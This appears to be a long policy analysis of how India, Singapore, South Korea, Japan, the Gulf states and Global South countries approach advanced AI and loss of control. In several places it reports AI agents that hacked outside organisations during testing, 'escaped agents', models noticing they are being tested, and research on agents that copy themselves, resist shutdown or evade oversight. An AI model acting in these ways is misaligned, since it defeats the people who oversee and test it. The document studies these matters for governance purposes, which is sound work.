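The argument starts from what people lack. In a preface to the guidelines, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, hopes for AI that helps diagnose illness in rural clinics, teaches children in their own languages and helps farmers cope with the climate. India already runs digital identity and payment systems on an enormous scale, and the committee wants to build AI services on top of them to keep the services cheap. Many of these services would have to work by voice and in many languages. If restraint delays them, it does real harm to the people who go without a diagnosis or a lesson.

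Another reason is that the committee expects wide adoption of AI to raise productivity and create jobs, given India's supply of talent. The Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its Economic Survey, says early evidence has tempered the more extreme predictions about work, and cites a Yale study of the American labour market. That study is weak evidence for India, whose labour market is very different. Officials have not relied on it entirely, since they also plan to study which occupations AI affects most and how to retrain people.

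India is also concerned about who writes the rules. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, complains in the guidelines' foreword that a few global players hold most of the world's computing power, data and models. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that each nation has the right to shape its own AI through its own models and deployment strategies, according to Business Standard's *Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA*. The urgent problems in that speech were food, fuel, fertiliser and finance. A few days earlier, he had told a meeting of Global South countries that AI must not create new divides and that these countries needed a part in decisions that affect them (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar urges Global South*).

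Events in June 2026 made this suspicion look reasonable. The American government, citing national security, asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, and the company suspended their access. Officials in New Delhi concluded that countries without their own capabilities risk depending on others' decisions, according to Deccan Herald's *India, France stress need to collaborate and develop AI* (2026). Modi and Macron set up a joint working group on AI governance the same week. India also sought reassurance from Washington and said the Americans had promised continued access, as Seth reported in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (2026).

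The American government cited the models' danger to justify a restriction that took useful tools away from people in another country, who had no say in it. Indians who distrust safety rules made abroad can cite this episode. But it also shows that the American government thought the models dangerous enough to interrupt a major company's business, so it is a poor reason for a country that imports them to worry less about them.

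India's strongest argument is probably that restraint at home would add little safety. If no Indian company is near the frontier, slowing Indian companies down does nothing to stop a dangerous model in California. The committee therefore prefers to regulate the uses of AI, through the existing regulators of banking, medicine and other sectors, and to leave the underlying technology alone. This works well for a biased loan decision but less well when the danger lies in the model itself, because a bank regulator cannot tell whether an imported model behaves differently when it detects a test. India also has more influence than the argument assumes, since foreign companies want its enormous number of users and would have to obey its laws to keep them.

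The phrase "all other things being equal" also limits the principle considerably. Other things are not equal when one side of the comparison includes a possible catastrophe, so officials can use the principle to decide what to do about a chatbot for farmers but not about AGI.

The Indian government has been less eager to fund AI development than to promote it in speeches. It allocated about 10,300 crore rupees (103 billion rupees, or roughly $1 billion) to the IndiaAI Mission over five years. According to the Takshashila Institution, it spent 19 crore in the year to March 2025, cut the next year's budget from 2,000 crore to 800 crore, and set aside 1,000 crore for the year after that. The 19 crore spent and the 1,800 crore budgeted add up to less than a fifth of the five-year allocation.

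### Loss of control in the guidelines

Ravindran and colleagues note in the introduction to the guidelines that some experts expect AI to outperform people in communication, scientific research and creative work within a decade. They ask what this would mean for governance but never fully answer. Their glossary of 28 terms has entries for agentic AI and small language models, but none for AGI or frontier AI.

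They do list loss of control as one of six categories of risk, because it could disrupt public order and safety. They warn that advanced systems might invent covert protocols to communicate with each other, or cooperate in ways people cannot control. Yet the ten-point overview at the front, which busy officials are most likely to read, lists only the other five categories.

In a short passage on mitigating loss of control, the committee says a person should be able to review an AI's output in critical decisions and override it before it does harm. It recognises that this fails when a system acts faster than anyone can follow, as in algorithmic trading, where computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. For such systems it suggests circuit breakers and built-in limits. It also wants regular testing, monitoring and audit trails in critical sectors.

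These are sensible precautions for a hospital or a power company that has bought an AI system. But they depend on problems starting after deployment and showing up in the outputs that people check. The American AI agents that hacked outside organisations in July 2026 did so while their own developers were testing them, so no Indian operator would have been in a position to override them.

Most of the framework is voluntary. The committee decided that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", and advised regulators to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless necessary. Companies would adopt codes and standards by choice, publish transparency reports, and report accidents to a national database without fear of penalties. Amlan Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told the German broadcaster DW that India favours self-regulation because it gives developers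 more freedom to innovate than the European Union's detailed rules do. Some voluntary measures may become mandatory as the industry matures, and the committee's long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks and capabilities.

It is harder to see how India would know when that moment has come. The committee wants an Indian system of risk assessment based on empirical evidence of harm, and tells regulators to give priority to harm that is real and present. This makes sense for deepfakes, which already hurt many Indian women. But like the Chinese ranking that put AGI near the bottom, this approach favours harms that have already happened. The committee also recommends looking ahead through scenario planning and simulation exercises, but their usefulness depends largely on whether anyone carries them out and whether ministers listen.

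### What does the AI Safety Institute do?

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, at an event where the government also offered researchers and companies more than 18,000 AI chips. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which universities and private companies join a central hub and take on projects. This is cheap and quick to expand, but it gives the hub few staff of its own to examine a frontier model.

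Ravindran and colleagues say the institute should test AI systems, draft standards, study emerging risks and train officials. It should also represent India in the international network of such institutes and advocate there for scale, diversity and inclusion. None of these tasks would require companies to hand over their models.

India has mostly funded projects on present harms. AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI* reports that the IndiaAI Mission received more than 400 proposals in its second round and chose five, on subjects including deepfake detection, bias auditing and the security of generative AI. Security testing comes closest to the problem of control, because people who break into AI systems learn how their safeguards fail. The mission's other technical work covers privacy, explaining AI decisions and "machine unlearning",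 which means removing the influence of particular data from a model.

In July 2026, a year and a half after the announcement, the government still said it was establishing the institute. The lawyer Prashant Mali pointed this out in Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, and added that the institute has no power to license a frontier model or order a shutdown. Britain's institute doesn't have these powers either, but it has tested frontier models and found that some misbehaved.

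### The Indian case for more caution

Mali argues that India may not build frontier models but "can certainly become the victim of one". On this view, control over safety is part of national sovereignty, and the law has to deal with what an AI system can do by itself as well as what it says. The Free Press Journal article argues that a government that neglects safety to speed up adoption may slow it down instead, because people will not trust AI agents with important work if the agents keep failing.

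Others want a body with real expertise or powers. A column in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* proposes an independent Indian institution to evaluate frontier models, along British lines. The reasoning is that once India's payment system, telephone networks and hospitals run on a few foreign models, a fault at one company could hit them all together. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the firm AiEnsured, goes further and wants an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay an unsafe release. Shinde (2026), in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*, quotes this view. (Padmanabhuni is a specialist in AI testing, a trade that would do well out of compulsory tests.)

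Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* praises the guidelines' values but warns that putting "innovation over restraint" while relying on voluntary measures could weaken the safeguards those values need.

These critics talk about cyberattacks, unreliable agents and dependence on foreign companies, and few rest their case on superintelligence. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called AI a double-edged sword in September and listed cyberattacks, fraud, manipulation of public opinion and interference in elections, all of which are ways people misuse AI. This focus probably makes the critics more persuasive in Delhi, since an official can accept all their arguments without believing in AGI. It also means that India could adopt many of their proposals and still have nobody studying whether advanced models will stay under human control.

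### Did the summer of 2026 change India's position?

India had begun to change course before the July incidents, because the skill of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, at breaking into old software had alarmed officials in April. That month the government formed a ten-member group of ministers and senior officials to coordinate AI policy, and Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* reported that the group was planning rules for every company offering AI in India. One official said of Mythos, "This is just the start", and expected other companies to match it within two to three years. By June the plans included requirements for frontier developers with Indian users and emergency powers to stop a particular AI tool or service, according to Business Standard's *On the anvil*. The group was still to direct public money to development, concentrating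 it on a few uses of AI that would show results within 12 to 18 months, probably in health, farming and education.

The incidents did not change this priority. In September, while OpenAI's escaped agents were in the news, Shinde reported that the government saw no reason to slow India's AI efforts, because they focused on applications and models suited to people's needs. That is a fair point about Indian models, but it does not apply to the American models that Indians use.

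The plans for a law did become broader. In October, NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law* reported officials as saying that frontier models might come under a separate safety framework, with tests in a closed environment and some form of vetting before release. Officials were also considering human approval for an agent's sensitive actions, compulsory incident reports and ways to stop an agent that behaves unsafely. They said this would require a law because the Indian government cannot restrict a model by executive order as the American government had done. Eleven months earlier, the official advice had been that India needed no separate AI law.

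It is hard to judge how much of this will survive. The officials were anonymous and were describing options for a consultation paper, which comes well before a bill. They also worried about burdening start-ups and researchers. And India was still working on AI supply chains with the American government, which opposes global rules. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) reports that in November the signatories proposed one working group on security and resilience and another on "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

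Vaishnaw had promised on 8 October to publish the consultation paper within a month, but it had still not appeared by early December. A ministry official told Hindustan Times (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*) that whenever the paper was ready, something else happened and the ministry had to update it. The latest reasons were new research by Anthropic on attacking encryption and the company's decision to hold back its next model until it had adequate safeguards. The paper would set out general principles and leave detailed rules to each sector's regulators, much as the 2025 guidelines had. The official gave no new publication date.

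## How do Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states treat advanced AI?

Singapore, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia share India's main problem, a growing reliance on models that other countries control. But they are richer, and most sell something that AI laboratories need. Their governments mostly discuss advanced AI as a matter of both security and industry, and seldom use the term AGI.

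Masaaki Taira, who used to oversee cybersecurity for the Japanese government, explained the security concern in an interview with Nippon.com, published in Russian as *Япония переходит к активной киберзащите*. He compared the American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, to an oil crisis. Importing countries can hold out for some months if the Strait of Hormuz closes, but access to a model ends at once if Washington orders it switched off. A country can't stockpile a model that runs on someone else's servers. It can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone may download, but those are roughly 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models.

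A country that makes memory chips, chipmaking materials or electricity earns money from the race towards AGI whether or not anyone builds AGI. So it doesn't need a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and it has some reason not to want the race to slow down.

### Singapore: an agenda for research

Singapore has no frontier laboratory, but it brings together researchers from rival laboratories and countries to write joint documents on AI safety. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, helped organise conferences on the subject in April 2025 and May 2026, and each produced a document called the Singapore Consensus.

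The first Singapore Consensus was Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues' *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A planning committee of eight drafted it from the *International AI Safety Report* and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants then commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe much the same process with a steering committee of 14. The committee includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and two leaders of China's AI safety association, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

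"Consensus" here means the text that remained after the rounds of comment. The contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, and the organisers left AI policy out of scope. This surely made agreement easier. A Chinese and an American researcher can both want better tests of whether a model resists being shut down, and still disagree about whether anyone should stop building such models.

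*Strengthening global AI safety*, an essay by officials of the Singaporean regulator for the OECD's AI policy site, describes the first Consensus as a response to concern that AI's abilities are outpacing people's capacity to evaluate and govern them. Casper and Mindermann write that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents have become a barrier to adoption, so a government that wants businesses to use agents also has a commercial reason to want them made safer.

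The 2025 edition divided research into risk assessment (how to measure dangers), development (how to build trustworthy systems), and control (how to monitor a system in use and intervene when it misbehaves). The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had convinced the contributors that prevention would not always work. Research on resilience includes faster repair of vulnerable software, ways to trace which agent did what online, and shared reporting of serious incidents. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

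Both editions define AGI and superintelligence, which few official or semi-official texts in Asia do, but they treat loss of control differently. The 2025 edition, by Tegmark and colleagues, gives AGI as an example of a system that people might lose control of. It emphasises how much experts disagree about the likelihood of this and concludes that the field needs better methods. The 2026 section on loss of control no longer mentions AGI or the range of opinion, and gives more space to what researchers can measure.

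Researchers first assess what a system could do to undermine control, such as evade oversight, acquire money and computing power, or carry out cyberattacks. They then assess its propensities, meaning how often and why it does these things. Casper and Mindermann report that researchers now test several of the component abilities separately, including whether an agent can copy itself, whether it resists shutdown, and whether it can improve its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and memory). Each result holds for a particular model, scaffold, task and budget, so an agent that copies itself when it has plenty of computing power might fail with half as much.

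This is progress, but a test of one component is weak evidence of whether a system could combine them all in the real world. Casper and Mindermann accept this, calling the assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", and write that current abilities are still too weak for a loss of control. The tests are also becoming less reliable. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 remarked so often that it was being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and nobody has verified that the supervisors are aligned.

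The 2026 edition describes a gradual loss of control and another kind that doesn't require an AI to rebel, in which people deliberately release autonomous agents. Some agents can already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, and Casper and Mindermann report credible fears that released agents could become something like an invasive species online. The contributors met two months before American laboratories disclosed that their agents had hacked outside organisations, so the warning about agents was not a response to those incidents.

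### South Korea: a law with a very high threshold

Of these countries, only South Korea has legal duties aimed specifically at the most powerful models. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The European Union's rules for large general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, though South Korean officials called their own duties a world first, as Jie reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). The Act covers "high-impact" AI in sensitive areas, transparency about generative AI and, most relevant here, the safety of "high-performance" AI.

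South Korea's AI Basic Act identifies high-performance AI mainly by how much computing a developer used to train it, so lawmakers did not have to define AGI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This is the total for all of training, although the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* and some other accounts describe it as operations per second. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, almost four months of nonstop running to reach that total.

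Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to agree on how intelligent the result is. But the test is crude because, as Tegmark and colleagues note, developers can use distillation to transfer a large model's knowledge to a smaller one, which might then be dangerous despite being far below the computing threshold.

Besides meeting the condition on computing power, a high-performance system must use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The company behind it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and manage safety incidents. It must also send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT by deadlines set out in a draft notice, which Baker Botts' *South Korean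 Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes. The minister can order inspections and corrections, or suspend a service. Foreign companies without a Korean office need a local representative, so in principle the law reaches an American or Chinese laboratory with Korean users, which India has not yet achieved.

In practice it may apply to nobody. When the Act took effect, the South Korean government believed that no existing model met the bar, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. This is hard to check because developers rarely publish how much computing they used. Some of the largest American models had probably already passed 10²⁶ operations, and if so, the government must have judged that they did not meet the other conditions. That judgement also covered only the models of January 2026, and laboratories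 have since released much stronger ones.

Critics think the government wanted this result. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* points out that the threshold is ten times as high as the European one, and that the ministry chose not to add to the list of high-impact uses. The government also promised companies at least a year without fines. But although the duty applies to no model today, the ministry could enforce it without a new law when a bigger model arrives.

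The ministry that enforces these duties also promotes the industry. In August 2025 it chose five teams, including ones led by Naver, SK Telecom and LG's AI laboratory, to build Korean foundation models, and asked them to aim for at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones. It has also planned a research programme on AGI. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a summary for American exporters, describes the Act as combining industrial promotion with basic obligations on safety and transparency.

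A high threshold suits the South Korean government because it exempts Korean developers with smaller budgets, and the companies most likely to reach the threshold first are foreign. If a Korean team ever got close to AGI, the ministry would have to regulate a project it had funded.

### Japan: much about agents, nothing about AGI

Japan's law requires much less of companies. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) describes AI as a foundation for economic and social development, creates a headquarters made up of the full cabinet and led by the prime minister, and requires a national plan. It has no penalties and no special duties for developers of frontier models. The government can study risks and cases of harm, and issue voluntary guidance to companies.

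Japan's cabinet adopted its first AI basic plan in December 2025 and replaced it less than seven months later because AI agents had changed the situation so much. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says that AI is turning from a tool for drafting documents into something that can make and carry out decisions for organisations, and that automated programming has made "AI creating AI" possible. Chinese officials treated similar developments in 2026 as a reason to guard against losing control. The Japanese plan lists these developments among AI's new abilities, alongside better reasoning and vision, and concludes that Japan must adopt agents faster.

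The plan never mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. It refers to "highly capable frontier AI", mainly as a source of cyberattacks and a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers do. It discusses human responsibility, and distinguishes between a person who takes part in each task and one who only monitors the process. But the risks it describes, such as chains of malfunctions and uncertainty over who is to blame, are those of faulty or misused agents. Government councils expected faster adoption to raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points, which would be a small effect for a technology that matched people at most cognitive work.

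Japan's government plans to expand the role of its AI Safety Institute, which it founded in February 2024 and which at first mainly wrote guides to evaluation and testing. According to the Cabinet Office, the institute is responsible for the technical evaluation of AI models, and the government will now hire more technical staff for it. The institute is to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, collect information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and examine technical controls such as guardrails. The plan also calls for a way to turn its results into changes in ministries' rules. This matters because the institute can do little about a dangerous model if no ministry has to respond to its findings. However, the law still doesn't require developers to hand over models for testing.

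Four months later the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, used the phrase "loss of control", which the plan had avoided. Speaking by video to a French-hosted meeting on AI security on 9 November 2026, she named it alongside cyberattacks as a new security challenge from frontier AI. *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), a report by the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp, reproduces her post about the speech. The report uses the phrase in its severe sense, for AI that evades attempts to stop it. Takaichi also said that Japan was reviewing its AI law and would use the institute's expertise to work with other countries on assessing risks.

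Japan then declined to join the safety document that came out of the meeting. The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the next day that the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. There is now good evidence that Japan's leaders recognise the risk, but much less evidence that they have decided what to do about it.

Japan's government will declare in its revised national security documents, due by the end of 2026, that it aims to make the country the leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). The documents will call for less reliance on foreign AI and for technology good enough to make Japan indispensable to other countries. Funding is to go to automated driving and "physical AI", which operates robots and other machines.

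Japan is aiming for third place, which doesn't require it to build AGI. Taira, who helped lead the ruling party's work on AI, said in the Nippon.com interview that Japanese companies would find it extremely hard to compete directly with models like Google's Gemini. An all-Japanese AI is politically attractive, but it would need its own chips, rare metals, data centres and cloud services as well as a model. Taira would rather make Japan indispensable in a few areas, so that cutting it off would hurt both sides. That might protect Japan from another government's decisions, but it wouldn't make foreign models safer.

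### The Gulf: who controls a hosted model?

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have used money and energy to bring frontier AI onto their own territory. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the region, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building part of it for OpenAI and its partners. The same month, Saudi Arabia launched Humain, which builds data centres, develops models and is owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

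The permission came with strict security and reporting requirements. "Control" in these deals mostly means control of the hardware, particularly keeping the chips out of China, and has little to do with whether a model obeys its operators. The host provides the land, buildings and electricity, but a foreign company decides what runs there. Saudi Arabia considered giving up even more authority in a 2025 draft law that would have allowed foreign governments to apply their own laws to data centres in the kingdom. This would reassure customers but leave Saudi regulators with less say over a dangerous system on Saudi soil.

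Both governments have also addressed control of AI systems themselves. They signed the declaration of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which warned of unintended problems in controlling frontier AI. The UAE's 2024 AI charter includes human oversight among its principles, and the country's leadership endorsed the September 2026 call. These commitments are general and don't require either government to change the terms of its data centre contracts.

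Two Emirati organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the state-backed laboratory behind the Falcon models, made more specific promises when they signed voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. They agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments cover their own models, which are not at the frontier, but not the stronger American models that will run in Abu Dhabi.

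A country that hosts data centres could ask for their hardware to include the features that Casper and Mindermann describe, which would let outsiders confirm who is running what, where and on how many chips, without revealing trade secrets. Engineers are still working out how to make such features efficient, and the best-known conditions on the Gulf's chips are those Washington imposed. One G42 employee contributed to the 2026 Consensus, but nobody from a Gulf government is listed as a contributor.

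### One scale for all of them

A government can name a danger in its documents, have a public institute test for it, or require companies by law to deal with it. Each step requires a greater commitment than the one before.

| | Named in documents | Tested by a public institute | Required by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | AGI, superintelligence and loss of control, in a research agenda that is not government policy | Yes, but the tests described below concern data leaks | No; the government relies on voluntary frameworks |
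| South Korea | AGI as a goal of research; the safety duties depend mainly on computing power | Yes, including a joint test of agents with Singapore | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations and with further conditions; no model met them in January 2026 |
| Japan | Loss of control, by the prime minister; neither AGI nor superintelligence in the 2026 plan | Yes, with a larger role planned for frontier models | No; the law is under review |
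| UAE | Human oversight and control, in general terms | No institute comparable to the other three | No duty comparable to South Korea's |
| Saudi Arabia | Control of frontier AI, in the 2023 declaration | No institute comparable to the other three | No duty comparable to South Korea's |

An institute with "AI safety" in its name may not be testing for loss of control, so the middle column is the easiest to misread. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's web page for the 2026 Consensus also presents two of its testing projects. In one, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages, and found that protections were inconsistent and often inadequate outside English. In the other, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents could complete routine office work without revealing sensitive information.

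These tests are useful in countries where people work in many languages and businesses are about to give agents access to their files. They are also somewhat relevant to control, since an agent that can't keep to simple limits on what it may share is unlikely to keep to more important ones. But an agent could pass both tests and still resist being shut down.

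## Why should a country with no frontier AI company worry about AGI?

Singapore and the Gulf states can bargain over advanced AI because its developers need something from them. Most of Africa, Latin America and South Asia has much less to offer, and no law that Kenya or Bolivia passes will change what an American laboratory trains next. A minister there could reasonably decide that AGI is a matter for other countries. The 2024 paper by Abungu and colleagues remains the fullest argument against that conclusion. One of its six arguments is that poor countries could lose export income. The other five are about war, dictatorship, manipulation, culture and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

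### The same technology, weaker defences

In each argument, highly capable AI from abroad does more damage in many Global South countries than it would elsewhere because of a weakness they share, such as corrupt courts or recurring civil war. Abungu and colleagues give Myanmar as a precedent. Fewer than 1% of its people had internet access in 2011, and about 44% had it by 2020. They gained information and work, but some people used the new platforms to spread hatred, which made ethnic violence worse.

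*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same idea more formally, separating the hazard (the source of danger) from the vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do harm) and the exposure (where the two meet). Its example is the global malaria eradication campaign that the World Health Organization ran from 1955, using much the same method everywhere. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health services were too weak to deal with existing cases while the money went to eradication.

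This reasoning is sound, but it applies to almost any technology. AI4D's *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) uses it for deepfakes, surveillance and unreliable models, which already exist. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* makes a similar point about fraud and cyberattacks, saying that countries that only consume frontier models may bear a disproportionate share of the risks. Abungu and colleagues accept that today's AI could cause some version of the harms they describe. To justify worrying about AGI in particular, they must show that much more capable systems would make those harms considerably worse.

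### Would poor countries get the weapons?

Africa had around 31 armed conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Abungu and colleagues think AI would make such wars more likely and more deadly. Leaders who send machines to fight lose fewer soldiers and face less anger at home. AI also lets unskilled fighters shoot as accurately as skilled ones, and lets small groups launch attacks that once took an army. Automated systems can make mistakes and exchange strikes before anyone intervenes. They expect highly capable AI to bring fully autonomous drone swarms and step-by-step help with making biological weapons.

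Abungu and colleagues argue that such weapons can reach rebels in poor countries even if the rebels, and often their governments, lack the money, computing power and expertise for them. They reason that foreign powers supply their allies, fighters adapt commercial products, smugglers bring in the rest, and prices fall. The spread of drones since they wrote is good evidence for this argument.

The UN recorded at least 880 civilians killed by drones in Sudan in the first four months of 2026, more than 80% of all the civilian deaths it recorded (Princewill, 2026, *‘You cannot hide from a drone strike’*). By comparison, the campaign group Drone Wars UK counted 943 civilian deaths from military drones in six African countries over the three years to November 2024 (Radio Dabanga, *Sudan Army Claims '100 Drones Downed in 10 Days'*). Sudan makes few of these weapons. The army flies Turkish drones,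 while its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, has Chinese-made ones that researchers link to suppliers in the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group. In May 2025 the paramilitaries attacked Port Sudan from hundreds of kilometres away and cut off the whole city's electricity (War on the Rocks, *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi*).

Lack of expertise has not stopped armed groups in the Sahel either. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), writing for a Moroccan think tank, studied 245 drone strikes there and around Lake Chad. In 2023 the groups were dropping home-made bombs from shop-bought quadcopters. By 2026 four groups had armed drones, some carrying warheads that pierce armour, and one attack used a swarm of 25. Training may take only weeks. A spokesman for one of the four, the Azawad Liberation Front, said that Ukrainian instructors had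 taught its members in a 30-day course, according to Axadle's *African Insurgents Take to the Skies as Aerial Threats Expand*. (Ukraine's government denies aiding armed groups.)

But very little of this is AI. Human pilots control the most advanced drones in the Sahel through fibre-optic cables, which work where jamming would block a radio signal. A "swarm" may be just 25 drones that people launched together. *Drones are Making Sudan's War Even Deadlier for Civilians* (Khaled, 2026) reports that a rights group said some drones in Sudan could distinguish targets visually, but that could describe a good camera with someone watching the screen. *'Killer robots' are becoming a real threat in Africa* (The Conversation, 2024) found only two possible deployments of autonomous weapons on the continent, one of them an American test in Gabon. Ireri and colleagues count a harm as a severe AI risk only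 if it would not have happened without frontier AI. Few if any of the deaths in Sudan have been shown to meet that standard.

There is good evidence that advanced weapons reach poor countries, but hardly any yet on how much more dangerous highly capable AI would make them. If anything, the drones are evidence that people can do a lot of killing without such AI.

Software should spread even more easily than drones, because copying a file costs almost nothing. Armed groups in the Sahel already use offline AI tools, including the French open-source model Mistral, to write training material and press releases and to help drones avoid jamming, according to the Dutch Caribbean News article *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*. If developers keep releasing open-weight models within a year or so of the best closed ones, rebels will soon have a model that can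 plan an attack. Biological weapons are harder to acquire this way, because even a group with perfect instructions needs a laboratory and people who can work in it.

### Dictatorships that don't need people

In 1977 only four Latin American countries were free of dictatorship, and by 1980 about 25 of 45 African countries had been through one-party or military rule. Abungu and colleagues argue that this history makes a return to repression more likely, and that weak courts, poorly enforced privacy laws and underfunded civil society would do little to prevent it. Governments could use AI agents to watch dissidents around the clock, delete criticism, send threats and make fake videos of opponents. There are already reports of AI-powered surveillance of journalists and politicians in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

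Highly capable AI would let a ruler stay in power with far fewer willing helpers. Facial recognition can help the police find a protester, but an officer still has to make the arrest, and officers sometimes refuse or change sides. AI that reliably follows orders would not refuse out of conscience or stage a coup, so a regime that had it might last much longer. This differs in kind from today's surveillance, which makes it perhaps the best reason in the paper to pay attention to AGI specifically.

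It is also hard to test, because no government has yet replaced its police or army with machines. Constant automated monitoring now looks feasible, though, as AI agents have become much better since 2024 at working for long periods without supervision. Nearly all of those Latin American dictatorships fell, which suggests that a country's past repression does not make future repression inevitable. Abungu and colleagues could answer that regimes often fall when soldiers and officials stop cooperating, and that AI might make their cooperation unnecessary.

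A dictator would also need a secure supply of AI. If a regime policed its people with an American model, Washington could end its access, as the cut-off of June 2026 showed. The regime could avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

The argument also assumes that AI does what its owner wants, as Abungu and colleagues acknowledge. They fear AI that pursues the wrong goals too. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that it will turn on everyone, but makes it more useful to a tyrant. A country that worries about both dangers should want obedient AI and limits on what anyone can order it to do.

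Governments are unlikely to heed this warning, since they are the ones who might misuse the technology. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, and national AI strategies from 13 countries. Every government presented AI as a route to development. When they discussed dangers, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and gave little attention to the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy or the risks of frontier systems. Morocco went furthest in discussing advanced AI. Iluobe and Selvan partly blame the difficulty of turning diffuse, uncertain dangers into policy. That is surely part of the explanation, but governments might also have their own reasons to say little about how AI could entrench them.

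### Does trust make people easy to manipulate?

Abungu and colleagues expect future AI to know a great deal about each user and to talk so naturally that it feels like a friend. People tend to follow advice from someone who feels like a friend. The manipulation might be deliberate, or the system might have learned it without anyone intending it, because training rewarded persuasive answers. Today's chatbots can already be persuasive, and Abungu and colleagues think a much more capable one could steer people without their noticing.

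The paper describes people in the Global South as especially vulnerable because they trust technology more and have had less schooling. It cites a 2023 survey by Gillespie and colleagues in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, although the paper's definition of the Global South excludes China. It also reports that 66% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa could read in 2020, compared with 89% worldwide, a figure taken from the website of a safari company's foundation. It also cites research by Siani and Green, who found that people with more education were less likely to believe scientific misinformation.

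None of this shows that people who trust AI are easier to manipulate. Someone can be hopeful about what AI will do for the economy and still ignore a chatbot's opinion of a politician. The surveys measured attitudes and the study of education measured belief in false claims, but neither tested whether an AI changed anyone's mind. A better test would be to try the same persuasion in several countries and check whether it worked more often where trust was higher. Abungu and colleagues cite no such experiment.

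People with little trust may not be much safer. *An Inflection Point in the AI Race* (Muggah, 2025), a paper for the Igarapé Institute in Brazil, cites an experiment in which personalised fraudulent emails written by AI fooled 54% of recipients, about as many as emails written by human experts. Generic scam emails fooled 12%. If more than half of people fall for a good attempt, the quality of the attempt may matter more than where the recipient lives. That makes manipulation a serious problem for everyone, but weakens the claim that it is worse in the Global South.

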